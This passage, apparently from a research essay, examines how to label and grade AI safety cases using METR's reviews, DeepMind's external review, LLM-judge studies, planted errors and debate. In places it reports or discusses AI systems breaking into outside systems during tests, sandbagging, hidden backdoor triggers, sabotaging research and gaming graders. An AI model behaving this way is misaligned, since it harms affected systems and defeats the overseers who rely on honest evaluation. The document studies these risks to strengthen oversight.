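Labels that stop at the first error also make no sense for a safety case, because its branches have no order and a mistake in one doesn't invalidate the others. It is better to label each inference by whether the parent claim would follow if everything beneath it were true. Reviewers can then label one branch without having to judge the others first, much as Barkallah and colleagues check each module of a proof on the assumption that earlier results hold.

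A missing hazard is harder to label because there is no step to mark. Anthropic partly solves this problem by including a seventh claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient", which a reviewer can mark as wrong after thinking of an overlooked danger. Marking it correct is much less informative, since that may only mean that no reviewer thought of one either.

### Why outcome labels are scarce and contested

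Few safety cases for advanced AI exist, and each gives at most one outcome label. The harms are also meant to be rare. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is $p$, the chance of $n$ safe years is $(1-p)^n$. Ruling out a yearly chance of $p$ or more with 95% confidence takes about

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

safe years. For a chance of 0.1%, that is 3,000 years of comparable use, or 300 years with ten comparable models in use at once. A catastrophe would be far more informative. If a developer claims 0.1% and a critic claims 10%, a single catastrophe shifts the odds a hundredfold towards the critic, but nobody wants to collect labels that way.

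Smaller incidents could provide some evidence, though people may discover them late. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed a batch, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In August, the company found a fourth case while gathering transcripts to share with METR. This case dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious.

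In March, after the January break-in but before its discovery, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low. METR agreed, partly because the model had been in use for weeks without a major incident. The break-in happened in a test rather than in ordinary use, so it doesn't contradict that record, but it does show that "no known incidents" depends on how thoroughly people have looked. Even a complete record with no incidents would not show that the argument was sound, because a weak model can be harmless even if its developer's argument for its safety is bad.

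People can also disagree about what counts as a bad outcome. DeepMind's case does not define "severe harm", so its reviewers adopted a threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. Feakins and colleagues quote an influential earlier definition of catastrophe that requires billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. An accident that killed 500 people could make a safety case wrong under the first definition but not the second.

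"Acceptable" adds a judgment about cost. British safety regulation requires a risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, so a developer may accept some remaining risk if reducing it further would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. Two reviewers could agree on the exact probability of every harm and still disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

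Since outcomes are so scarce, the practical substitute is an expert reviewer's verdict. One verdict isn't enough, because a conclusion and the argument for it can need different labels. In METR's review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the conclusion was probably right but did not think the report established it, so the outcome label would be "correct" and the process label "not established".

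Barrett, Fox and colleagues distinguish three kinds of safety argument: that the system can't cause the harm (inability), that safeguards would prevent the harm (control), and that the system wouldn't try to cause it (trustworthiness). Anthropic's eight claims include all three. METR agreed mainly because of the inability arguments. The reviewers had less faith in the safeguards, partly because examples left out of the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

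Some invented numbers illustrate how much the reason matters. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is capable enough, is misaligned and gets past the safeguards. The last column shows the risk from a later model that has a 50% chance of being capable enough, with everything else unchanged.

| Main reason for low risk | Capable enough | Misaligned | Gets past safeguards | Risk now | Risk later |
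|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | 0.2% | 50% | 50% | 0.05% | 12.5% |
| Trustworthiness | 5% | 2% | 50% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

Both rows should get the same outcome label today. A grader trained only on that label would have no training signal to distinguish them, even though their later risks differ by a factor of 25.

METR gave an even clearer split verdict in May 2026, on an earlier report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. METR (2026) found several faults, and they are of different kinds:

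- Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one, which is a plain factual error.
- It drew conclusions about overall risk from a survey of how staff used the model, and METR thought the survey too small and too coarse to provide much evidence. The survey results may be accurate, but the inference from them is weak.
- It overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully. This is a missing hazard.

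METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. So a reviewer needs at least two labels for the top claim, one for whether it is probably true given everything the reviewer knows and one for whether the case itself supports it. For the May review, the first label is "yes" and the second is "no".

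The second label also gives a grader more to learn from. METR (2025) did its first review of this kind in October 2025, on Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The latest is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November.

| Date of review | Risk in question | Was the risk as low as Anthropic concluded? | Main reservation |
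|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage, Opus 4 and 4.1 | Yes | Disputed part of the core claim |
| March 2026 | Sabotage, Opus 4.6 | Yes | Several sub-claims were weak |
| May 2026 | Automated research, Opus 4.6 | Yes | Evidence did not establish the conclusion |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, models up to July 2026 | Probably | Far from adequate for ruling out misalignment |
| November 2026 | Automated research, models up to July 2026 | Yes | Models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

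A grader could match METR's verdict on the level of risk every time by always agreeing with the developer. That grader would learn nothing about safety arguments, and it would fail on the first case where the risk was actually high. METR's reservations differ from one review to the next, so a grader has to read the argument to match them.

Five reviews are far too few to train a grader, and they all come from one organisation assessing one developer, but each contains many judgments. METR also published separate reviews of the original and revised versions of some reports, including those it examined in March and May. These pairs could be especially useful as training data because the conclusion stays the same while the argument for it changes.

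### The external review of Google DeepMind's case

The DeepMind review is a good source of labels on individual steps. Six people each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. They had backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its top claim before the project started and was able to comment on a draft, but was otherwise little involved.

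The team followed Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering that aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Each member first read the case alone and wrote down concerns. Two members then each reviewed one branch of the logic, criticised each other's work, and attached defeaters to the argument where they found doubts. The team also independently worked out how the model might cause harm, weighed the evidence, and wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments against relying on the original.

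The most important defeater concerns the claim that a misaligned model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans. DeepMind supported this with the premise that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found no worked examples or formal analysis behind the premise, only a short analogy with human employees, and they looked for counterexamples:

- In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more of losses in the UK alone.
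- In August 2012, a faulty code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so only the CrowdStrike example clearly counts as severe. One example is still enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. Nobody at CrowdStrike was hiding anything, which supports the reviewers' point that access to a privileged system can matter more than stealth. But the example doesn't show how likely a scheming model would be to get a harmful change accepted, so the defeater invalidates the inference without showing that the model was dangerous.

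Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues weighed each test result by asking whether it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model without the dangerous ability fails a test 95% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 10% of the time, a failure multiplies the odds that the tested model lacks the ability by 9.5. But if a model with the ability would fail half the time, because it underperforms on purpose or the test is unlike real use, a failure multiplies those odds by only 1.9.

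The reviewers used five categories, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation", because they considered numbers of this kind too subjective to report. The tests gave moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak confirmation that it lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment. The results for situational awareness followed the same pattern. A label on a test result therefore needs to name the exact claim the result is supposed to support.

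The three counter-cases attack different parts of the argument:

- The tests can't show that the abilities are absent. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly, and several stealth tests overlapped, so there was less independent evidence than their number suggested.
- Human oversight may not work as the case assumes. AI systems can act faster than people and produce more than people can read, and many copies can make the same mistake together. Reviewers also get tired or trust the machine too much.
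- Testing the finished model isn't enough. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine also require evidence about how an organisation designs and manages a product.

The third counter-case would apply to almost any safety case that rests on tests of a finished model, so it is less useful for judging this one. A developer could fully accept it and still have the best available evidence that a model is safe.

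Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used its safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. The published case also left unclear whether "internal deployment" covered only DeepMind's own staff or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees, and whether the system included tools and long-term memory. DeepMind may have hazard analyses that it did not publish. Because so many defeaters were unresolved, the team did not try to estimate overall confidence.

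The review did not conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unsafe. It provides many process labels but no outcome label. Some of the process labels are also neither "correct" nor "incorrect". An inference can be unsupported only because the developer left out a document, and a grader should not learn to mark that inference as incorrect. Reviewers need a third option, such as "can't be judged from this text".

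The reviewers tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the developer's bias toward finding it safe. METR instead gave its best guess. Both approaches are reasonable, but a dataset that mixed them would contain the kind of differences between raters that a developer must model or remove when experts disagree.

### Putting a number on confidence

A reviewer can state how much confidence a claim deserves instead of labelling it true or false. Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare this to judging a weather forecaster. If it is sunny on 19 of every 20 days for which the forecaster predicts sun, listeners can have 95% confidence in the next such forecast. This is difficult to do for AI safety cases because they have no comparable track record.

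They therefore tried to build up confidence from the parts of a case. They took a fragment of the cyber case with seven components, all of which had to hold, and combined the confidence $p_i$ in each component in two ways:

$$\text{product} = \prod_{i=1}^{7} p_i \qquad \text{sum of doubts} = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{7} (1-p_i)$$

Multiplying the confidence in each component assumes that the components are independent. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives a lower limit on overall confidence that holds even if they aren't. With seven components, each needs about 99.3% confidence to reach 95% overall under either method. If confidence in each is 90%, the product is 48% and the lower limit is 30%. A complete case might have 100 components, and each would then need about 99.95%.

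Human judgment about future attacks is much less precise than that. Barrett, Fox and colleagues think separate lines of argument for the same claim might help, as they do in DeepMind's second branch. Without them, anyone who multiplies honest confidence labels through long safety cases will reject nearly all of them, including the sound ones.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues propose a version of the Delphi method to get the estimates for single components. In the usual method, a group of experts make separate estimates, read each other's reasons and then revise. In this version, language models take the experts' place, which makes the process repeatable and leaves a written record. Repeatable estimates can still be wrong in the same way each time, as the checks on step labels by repeated readings showed. The researchers found numerical confidence hard to estimate, and thought the attempt was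 useful mainly because it improved the case. The DeepMind reviewers came to a similar view a year later. Two of them weighed the evidence formally and found the exercise valuable, but did not find its outputs directly useful.

A confidence label also applies only to the exact wording of a claim. "The system poses no cyber risk" deserves less confidence than "the chance of losses above $1 billion is at most 1%", even when the evidence is the same. So a model trained to write safety cases could raise its score by weakening the top claim. Weakening a claim is sometimes honest. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic changed its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", while noting that the evidence could still support "very low". To prevent dishonest weakening, a developer would have to fix the top claim before training and grade only the support for it.

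The 2025 proposal is probably more useful for deciding what to label first. It ranks defeaters by how much they would lower confidence in the top claim, whether they would break its logic, how likely they are to hold up, and how much work it would take to resolve them. Expert time is as scarce here as it was for PRM800K, so experts should label defeaters that could overturn the whole case before those that affect only minor details.

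### The York critique

Feakins and colleagues, at the University of York, argue that most work on safety cases for advanced AI leaves out much of the method used in other industries. In those industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the system and update it until the system is retired. AI safety researchers mostly describe a document that a developer writes just before deployment. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not just because test flights haven't crashed.

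A developer that starts its safety case late also identifies hazards late. In established practice, engineers first list what could go wrong, then try to remove each hazard, then reduce the ones they can't remove and record what is left. An AI developer that followed this order might leave dangerous biological information out of the training data instead of testing afterwards whether the model outputs it. If the developer considers hazards only at the end, the safety case can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", an exercise that confirms a decision already made.

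They also object to claims that are followed by evidence with no argument linking the two. Their example is the sub-claim that the system poses "no risk of novel cyberattacks", from the same cyber template that Barrett, Fox and colleagues used. When nobody has written down why the evidence supports the claim, a labeller has no inference to judge and has to guess what the developer meant. Two labellers who guess differently may appear to disagree about safety.

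Feakins and colleagues draw a small tree of their own. The top goal is that the system does not lead to a catastrophic impact. Beneath it are two hazards: deceptive alignment (a model only pretending to share its developers' aims) and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under each hazard, they place controls during development, deployment and later use, with evidence under each control. The tree is only an illustration, since a system could cause a catastrophe in many other ways.

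Some of the critique doesn't carry over easily. Car makers can follow a standard that sets how much care each level of risk requires, but advanced AI has no such standard. Feakins and colleagues also expect many quantitative engineering methods to struggle with systems this unpredictable. Their advice about timing has a benefit for graders that they don't discuss. If a developer revises a case throughout development and reviewers comment on each version, the case would produce many more labelled examples than one written once.

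### Who reviews safety cases now

METR does much of the published outside review, and the terms of its reviews have changed quickly. For the October review of the misalignment section, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

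On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, along with company computers and workspace. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), who reported the arrangement for the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, added that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the resulting risk analysis. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside AI companies. Groups without inside access can still review what developers publish, as the DeepMind reviewers did.

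Better access should make the reviewers' verdicts more accurate, but it can make them less useful as training labels. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions. A grader trained on the public text and those conclusions would have to guess the verdict from other cues, without the evidence behind it.

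Even the full evidence leaves some questions open. METR reports that much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives more general reasons for caution about "verifying" safety cases. There are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to check. When a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to know whether training made it safer or taught it to do well on the test.

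For public safety cases, the most usable label is a reviewer's judgment of whether the published evidence supports a particular claim, because other people can check that judgment against the same text. If a verdict depends on redacted evidence, people who disagree with it can't tell whether the reviewer made a mistake or knew something they didn't.

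## Building and testing a grader of safety cases

Nobody appears to have trained a grader on reviewers' judgments of whether the evidence in a safety case supports its claims. The closest work concerns assurance cases, which include safety cases as well as structured arguments about security and reliability. Researchers have prompted general-purpose models to review assurance cases and trained small classifiers to score the objections that models write.

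### Prompting models to review a case

In *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), four models reviewed four assurance cases, including one for an instant messaging server and one for a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves pain relief. The largest case had 76 elements. By comparison, the safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages.

The models applied four criteria from the standard for Goal Structuring Notation. The easiest is whether a reader can follow the argument, and the hardest is whether its premises are convincing enough to support its conclusion. One prompt only described the criterion. A second added rules requiring the model to name the faulty element, describe the fault and suggest a fix, and a third also included a worked example. Five runs of every combination produced 960 reviews.

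Nobody had a full list of the true faults in these cases, so one of the researchers rated each review from 1 (best) to 5 for how informative, coherent and useful it was.

| Model | All ratings, criterion only | All ratings, rules and example | Usefulness on structure, rules and example | Usefulness on criticism, rules and example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 1.95 | 1.90 | 3.00 |
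| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.35 | 3.15 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.49 | 2.55 | 3.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.53 | 3.50 | 3.55 |

The rules and example improved all four models' reviews. But three of the models were much more useful for finding structural errors, such as duplicate labels, than for criticising the argument, which is the main job of a safety-case grader.

Most of the models gave generic comments when they didn't have the rules. All four sometimes invented faults and overlooked unsupported goals, with or without the rules. In the pump's safety case, two goals are labelled G3. The one about preventing overinfusion has no evidence beneath it, as DeepSeek-R1 correctly pointed out. Gemini reported the same fault for both goals, although the one about underinfusion has evidence. The models also treated it as a problem with the case when the researchers hadn't supplied a document.

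An objection can contain little information, even in a review that Yu and colleagues present as a success. DeepSeek-R1 objected that a set of testing logs might not support the two claims that relied on it if the logs did not cover both design and operation. One could raise the same objection to almost any evidence that two claims share.

The models also gave each case an overall mark from 1 (perfect) to 5. Their averages were mostly around 3, but their agreement on individual marks was close to chance. Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. So a developer would have learned little from any one model's overall mark.

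All four models are now old, and current ones would surely do better. It is hard to say how much better, because the study measured how much one person liked the reviews, not how many faults the models found. The study could have counted some of the faults found, since the pump case has known duplicate labels and unsupported goals. The researchers report only that the models reliably found at least half of the duplicates.

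### Scoring the objections that models write

Gohar and Lutz (2024) were among the first to propose using language models to find defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt part of a safety case. A model can produce hundreds, and someone then has to decide which are worth an engineer's time.

Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, tried to automate that decision. They used 171 defeaters (172 elsewhere in the paper) that GPT-4 had written for an earlier study of two industrial cases. One case covers a car's adaptive cruise control and the other the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage. Two people had marked three parts of each defeater from 0 to 2: what the flaw is, where it is in the case, and why it matters. A specific and reasonable statement gets 2, and a generic one gets 1.

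For example, one defeater was that the collider relies entirely on its beam loss monitors to detect a dangerous loss of beam. It scored 2 for the flaw and 2 for the location, but only 1 for the reason, which was the broad point that the monitors might fail.

The two reviewers agreed least about the reasons. In the cruise control case, they gave the same mark to 42 of 75 reasons (56%), while chance alone would produce about 57% agreement. Cohen's kappa for the three parts ranged from −0.02 to 0.44 across the two cases, so the labels are too inconsistent to be a good basis for training.

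Rohlinger and colleagues trained classifiers mainly on defeaters the reviewers had agreed on, and tested them on 92 defeaters, most of which the reviewers had disagreed on. Their main result is an F1 score of 0.84, but this seems to count a classifier's mark as right if it matches either reviewer's. The same classifier scored between 0.43 and 0.69 when compared with one reviewer at a time.

When two reviewers disagree, a grader can easily match one of them. In the cruise control test set, the published agreement figures imply that both reviewers withheld the top mark for only about 2 of the 42 reasons. A grader that gave every reason the top mark would therefore match at least one reviewer on about 40. The classifier nearly did this, giving the top mark to 40 of the 42.

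The paper also reports that the classifier agreed with the reviewers better than they agreed with each other. But the test set consists largely of disagreements, which pushed the reviewers' kappa on those reasons down to −0.50. A grader that always gives the same mark has a kappa of 0, so it would also score a higher kappa than the reviewers. The study is better evidence that defeaters are hard to label consistently than that the grader works.

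Clearer records of defeaters might help. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the reason for raising each defeater, the assumptions behind it and how badly it could damage the argument. It also warns about "confidence-inflating" defeaters, presumably weak objections that make a case look well tested once answered. A grader that rewarded cases for the number of defeaters answered would encourage people to add more of these.

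### The comparison that nobody has made

Neither study compares a grader trained on outcome labels with one trained on process labels, and no published study appears to do so for safety cases. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) comes closest. It analyses in theory how much step labels help when the number of training examples is fixed. Its example is a regulatory decision, where a labeller could mark each of 12 steps of legal reasoning or only the final verdict. The grader in this analysis predicts whether the reasoning reaches the right answer, so even a complete theory would not show which labels best teach a grader to find the faulty step.

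There is also little evidence for using language models in this field at all. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) set out to see "whether there was any science behind the buzz". According to Yu and colleagues, Graydon and Lehman concluded that a definite answer would need more research.

### Why known errors help

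A test with known errors doesn't depend on one person's opinion of each review. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI used this approach for code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), where they trained CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code. They paid programmers to put subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The programmers also checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then judged whether critiques of the altered code mentioned that bug.

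CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than experienced programmers who typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. Current models are far stronger, but two findings about the method are still useful:

- Raters agreed with each other more when they had a description of a known bug to look for. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that less consistent ratings were the reason.
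- Longer critiques caught more bugs and also contained more imaginary ones. A test that counts only the errors caught would therefore favour a critic that complains about everything.

The researchers also acknowledge that the inserted bugs were harder to spot and usually more serious than the ones models make naturally. The study didn't cover faults spread across many lines of a program. Many of the worst faults in a safety case are spread out in this way. For example, an assumption in one branch may contradict evidence in another.

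*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to medicine, law, science and other subjects. Some of the errors in the solutions were models' own mistakes, while people or models deliberately inserted others. Experts checked the errors and recorded what was wrong. The researchers then tested separately whether a model could tell that a solution was flawed and whether it could name the flaw. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o did about as well as Claude Opus 4 at telling that a solution was flawed, but worse at naming the flaw.

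The table shows how often the best model and human experts named the recorded flaw.

| Material | Best model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | 80% | 34% |
| Sentences in legal arguments | 82% | 59% |
| Sentences about surgery | 82% | 85% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 77% | 60% |
| Such arguments with the right verdict but wrong reasons | 40% | 26% |

The last row is the most relevant to safety cases, because METR's reviewers have repeatedly agreed with a developer's conclusion while rejecting part of the argument for it. The experts' low score suggests that the test itself creates part of the difficulty, since people can describe the same flaw in different ways. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are outdated and the gap between the last two rows may have shrunk, but the more recent results on physics solutions and advanced proofs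 suggest that it hasn't closed.

### A proposed procedure

The procedure below is a proposal based on these results and the earlier ones from mathematics. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

First, reviewers would label each inference "yes", "no" or "can't be judged from this text", depending on whether it holds. For every "no", the reviewer would record the reason, any assumption behind it and how much it weakens the top claim, as *Defeater Cards* recommends. Two reviewers should label some of the same inferences so that the developer learns early whether people can agree on them.

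The next step is to plant errors. A safety engineer would edit a copy of a case so that one inference fails, and write down what is now wrong. The edits should resemble faults that reviewers have found in real cases:

| Original | Planted error | What the grader should report |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the model that the developer will release | The same tests, run on an earlier version | The evidence is about a different system |
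| "The model failed 37 of 40 hacking tasks, so it rarely succeeds at such tasks" | "…so it can't help attackers" | The claim goes beyond the evidence |
| Two tests with separate data, counted as independent evidence | Two tests with the same data, still counted as independent | The evidence counts twice |
| Four hazards, and a claim that the list is complete | One hazard removed, with the same claim | A hazard is missing |
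| "Internal use" means one team throughout | "Internal use" means the whole company in one branch | The meaning of a term changes |

The grader should read both versions without knowing which is which. It succeeds on a pair if it reports the planted error in the edited copy but not in the original. This tests for false alarms as well as missed errors, and it works even if the original has other unnoticed faults. The engineer should also make harmless edits of about the same length, so that the grader can't succeed just by noticing signs of editing. McAleese and colleagues ran a similar check by training models to detect whether somebody had tampered with the code.

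Planted errors would also allow the missing comparison between outcome and process supervision. A developer could train two graders from the same model on the same pairs. One would learn only which copy supports its top claim better, a kind of outcome label. The other would also learn which inference the engineer had broken. The developer would then test how well both graders find errors in cases that neither had seen, including kinds of error absent from the training data. The test would need about 290 errors for each grader to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a grader that finds 80% of them from one that finds 70%, or probably fewer if both read the same errors.

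Developers should save published expert reviews for a final check because there are so few. If a grader reached the same overall verdict as METR on all five of METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, that would show with 95% confidence only that it agrees with METR at least 55% of the time ($0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.55$). A better check is whether the grader finds the reservations METR wrote down. Developers who keep adjusting a grader until it passes this check will need new reviews to test it again.

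If a developer also wants to use the grader as a reward, the test must be stricter because of reward hacking. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports experiments on rule-based decisions where a program could check every reason exactly. Solvers exploited graders that erred towards approval, while graders that erred towards rejection only weakened the training signal. A grader's rate of wrong choices on a set of test cases predicted these outcomes better than its overall accuracy did. The paper recommends measuring those errors before training and, if the grader must err, making it err towards rejection. The experiments used models of at most 4 billion parameters and a narrow kind of rule, so the results are only a starting point for safety cases. Still, wrongly approving a dangerous system is clearly worse than sending a sound case back for another review.

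### What twenty planted errors can show

Suppose a grader finds all 20 planted errors in a test. If its true detection rate is $p$ and the errors are independent, the chance of this result is $p^{20}$. The lowest rate that the result doesn't rule out with 95% confidence satisfies

$$p^{20} = 0.05, \qquad p = 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.86$$

A perfect score on 20 errors supports a detection rate of about 86% or more, so the grader could still miss about one error in seven. If it misses one of the 20, the lower limit falls to about 78%. To support a rate of at least 95%, it would have to find 59 out of 59.

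These figures apply only to errors like the planted ones. If one engineer came up with all 20 errors, the figures are much weaker evidence about errors in general, whatever result the formula gives. Several people should therefore write the errors, and the developer should report results separately for each kind of error.

False alarms need the same attention. Suppose a case has 40 inferences, two of which are bad, and the grader flags 90% of bad inferences and 10% of sound ones. On average, it will raise 1.8 correct alarms and 3.8 false ones, so about a third of its alarms will be correct. A reviewer can easily check six alarms, but a case with 2,000 inferences, the same proportion of bad ones and the same error rates would produce about 190 false alarms.

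### Keeping the findings apart from the verdict

The grader should report its findings on individual inferences separately from its overall verdict, because there is no reliable way to turn one into the other. Suppose it gives each of 40 inferences a 99% chance of being sound, and the argument needs all of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole argument is sound is

$$0.99^{40} \approx 0.67$$

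The true figure could be much higher or lower. If all the doubts come from one shared assumption, such as that the model behaves in use as it did in testing, the inferences are either all right or all wrong, and the whole argument has a 99% chance of being right. If no two errors can occur together, the chance is 60%. It could be lower still if the grader scored each inference as though the shared assumption were true. If that assumption has an 80% chance of being true, the figure calculated by treating the inferences as independent would drop to about 54%.

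Small errors in the scores matter too, as they do in long proofs. If each inference had a 99.9% chance of being sound, the whole argument would have a 96% chance, and few test sets are large enough to tell a 99% grader from a 99.9% one. The rules for combining step scores in mathematics don't solve this problem. A useful report would list the doubtful inferences, the assumptions that several of them share, and the top-level claims that depend on them. The overall verdict would be a separate judgment about whether the case supports its top claim.

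The grader should also abstain when it is unsure. Uesato and colleagues found that abstention cut wrong answers about fivefold on grade-school math problems. In a safety case, abstaining on one inference will often be more useful than abstaining on the whole case. The models that Yu and colleagues tested could have marked inferences "can't be judged from this text" where a case referred to documents they hadn't been given. The developer would then know which documents to supply. Abstentions must count in the test results, because a grader that judges only the easy inferences can score very well and still be of little use.

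### Errors that nobody can locate

Planting an error requires knowing where it is, so the test can't measure how a grader handles errors that nobody can locate. Errors like these came up in research on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue about a question and a person judges the result. *Debate update*, published by Barnes and Christiano in December 2020, described experiments with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called these obfuscated arguments and had no fix for them.

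*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) uses prime numbers to explain the problem. Suppose Alice claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 1,000 ranges that are equally likely to contain a factor, and claims for each range that it contains none. Exactly one of these claims is false. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors, so neither Alice nor her opponent can tell which claim is false.

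A process grader with perfectly calibrated scores would give each claim 0.999. The lowest score is then 0.999 and the product is about 0.37, although the conclusion is certainly false. A grader can easily reach the right overall verdict here but can't label the faulty step, which is the reverse of the usual situation with lucky answers. This is another reason to keep the overall verdict separate from the step labels, and to let a grader reject an argument without naming a faulty step when it has strong evidence against the conclusion.

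Something similar could happen in a safety case. A developer might divide all the situations a model could face into 1,000 kinds and argue that the model behaves safely in each. If the model has a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, one of those claims is false. Reviewers might have good reason to suspect a trigger, such as evidence that someone tampered with the training data, but have no practical way to find it.

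Advanced AI could make such arguments more common. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that reasoning may be short enough for an AI to check but impossibly long when broken into steps that people can check. A debate can then follow only a few paths through the argument and may miss the error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a version of debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks the question into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability. In the prime number example, Bob can give every claim 99.9%. Alice can't show that any particular estimate is wrong, because she doesn't know which claim is false either. Bob's estimates also imply that about one of the 1,000 claims is false, so Alice can't win by hiding the error.

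Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline how a developer could use this method to argue that an AI system is safe. Their hypothetical system does AI research inside a company, and the danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by producing false results. Debate would train it to answer honestly, and the training would continue while the system is in use. The argument depends on several assumptions:

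- The debate method really does prevent obfuscated arguments from winning.
- The answers are stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion.
- The system doesn't avoid good strategies in training to keep the developer from reinforcing them. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to guarantee this.
- Human judgments, or the model that simulates them, have no serious systematic errors. Random errors matter less because they should average out.
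- The stakes are low, so that a few bad actions can't cause a disaster.

The stability assumption excludes many arguments that a safety case might use. Alice's claim needs all 1,000 parts to be true, so raising the probability of each part from 99.9% to 100% raises the probability of the whole claim from 37% to 100%. When stability fails, the method gives no answer, which is safe but unhelpful. A safety case that needs all of its 40 inferences is also rather unstable by this standard, but less so if it has independent lines of argument for the same claim. A developer who wants a case that graders can judge therefore has a reason to use shorter chains of inference and more independent lines of argument.

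Another weakness, which doesn't involve any computation, is that a debater can use the same word in different senses in different parts of an argument, so that every part is true but the conclusion doesn't follow. Judges who see only one part at a time won't notice. The method by Brown-Cohen and colleagues doesn't prevent this, but other kinds of debate do, because a debater can be questioned about earlier statements. The simplest protection for a safety-case grader is to compare the definitions used in different branches. The planted change of meaning in the table above would test this.

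The low-stakes assumption depends on how many bad actions the system takes. If it takes 10,000 actions and 0.1% are bad, about 10 will be bad, so the argument works only if successful sabotage needs clearly more than 10. Buhl and colleagues limit the damage by keeping the system in an offline data centre and resetting it after each task. They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques", and they list as an open question whether obfuscated arguments would arise in practice as theory predicts.

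That assumption would be hardest to meet if the grader's approval were enough to release a dangerous system. One wrong approval could cause a disaster, and further training would come too late to prevent it. Even if a grader met all the other assumptions, it would therefore be safer to use it to raise objections for human reviewers than to let it make the decision.
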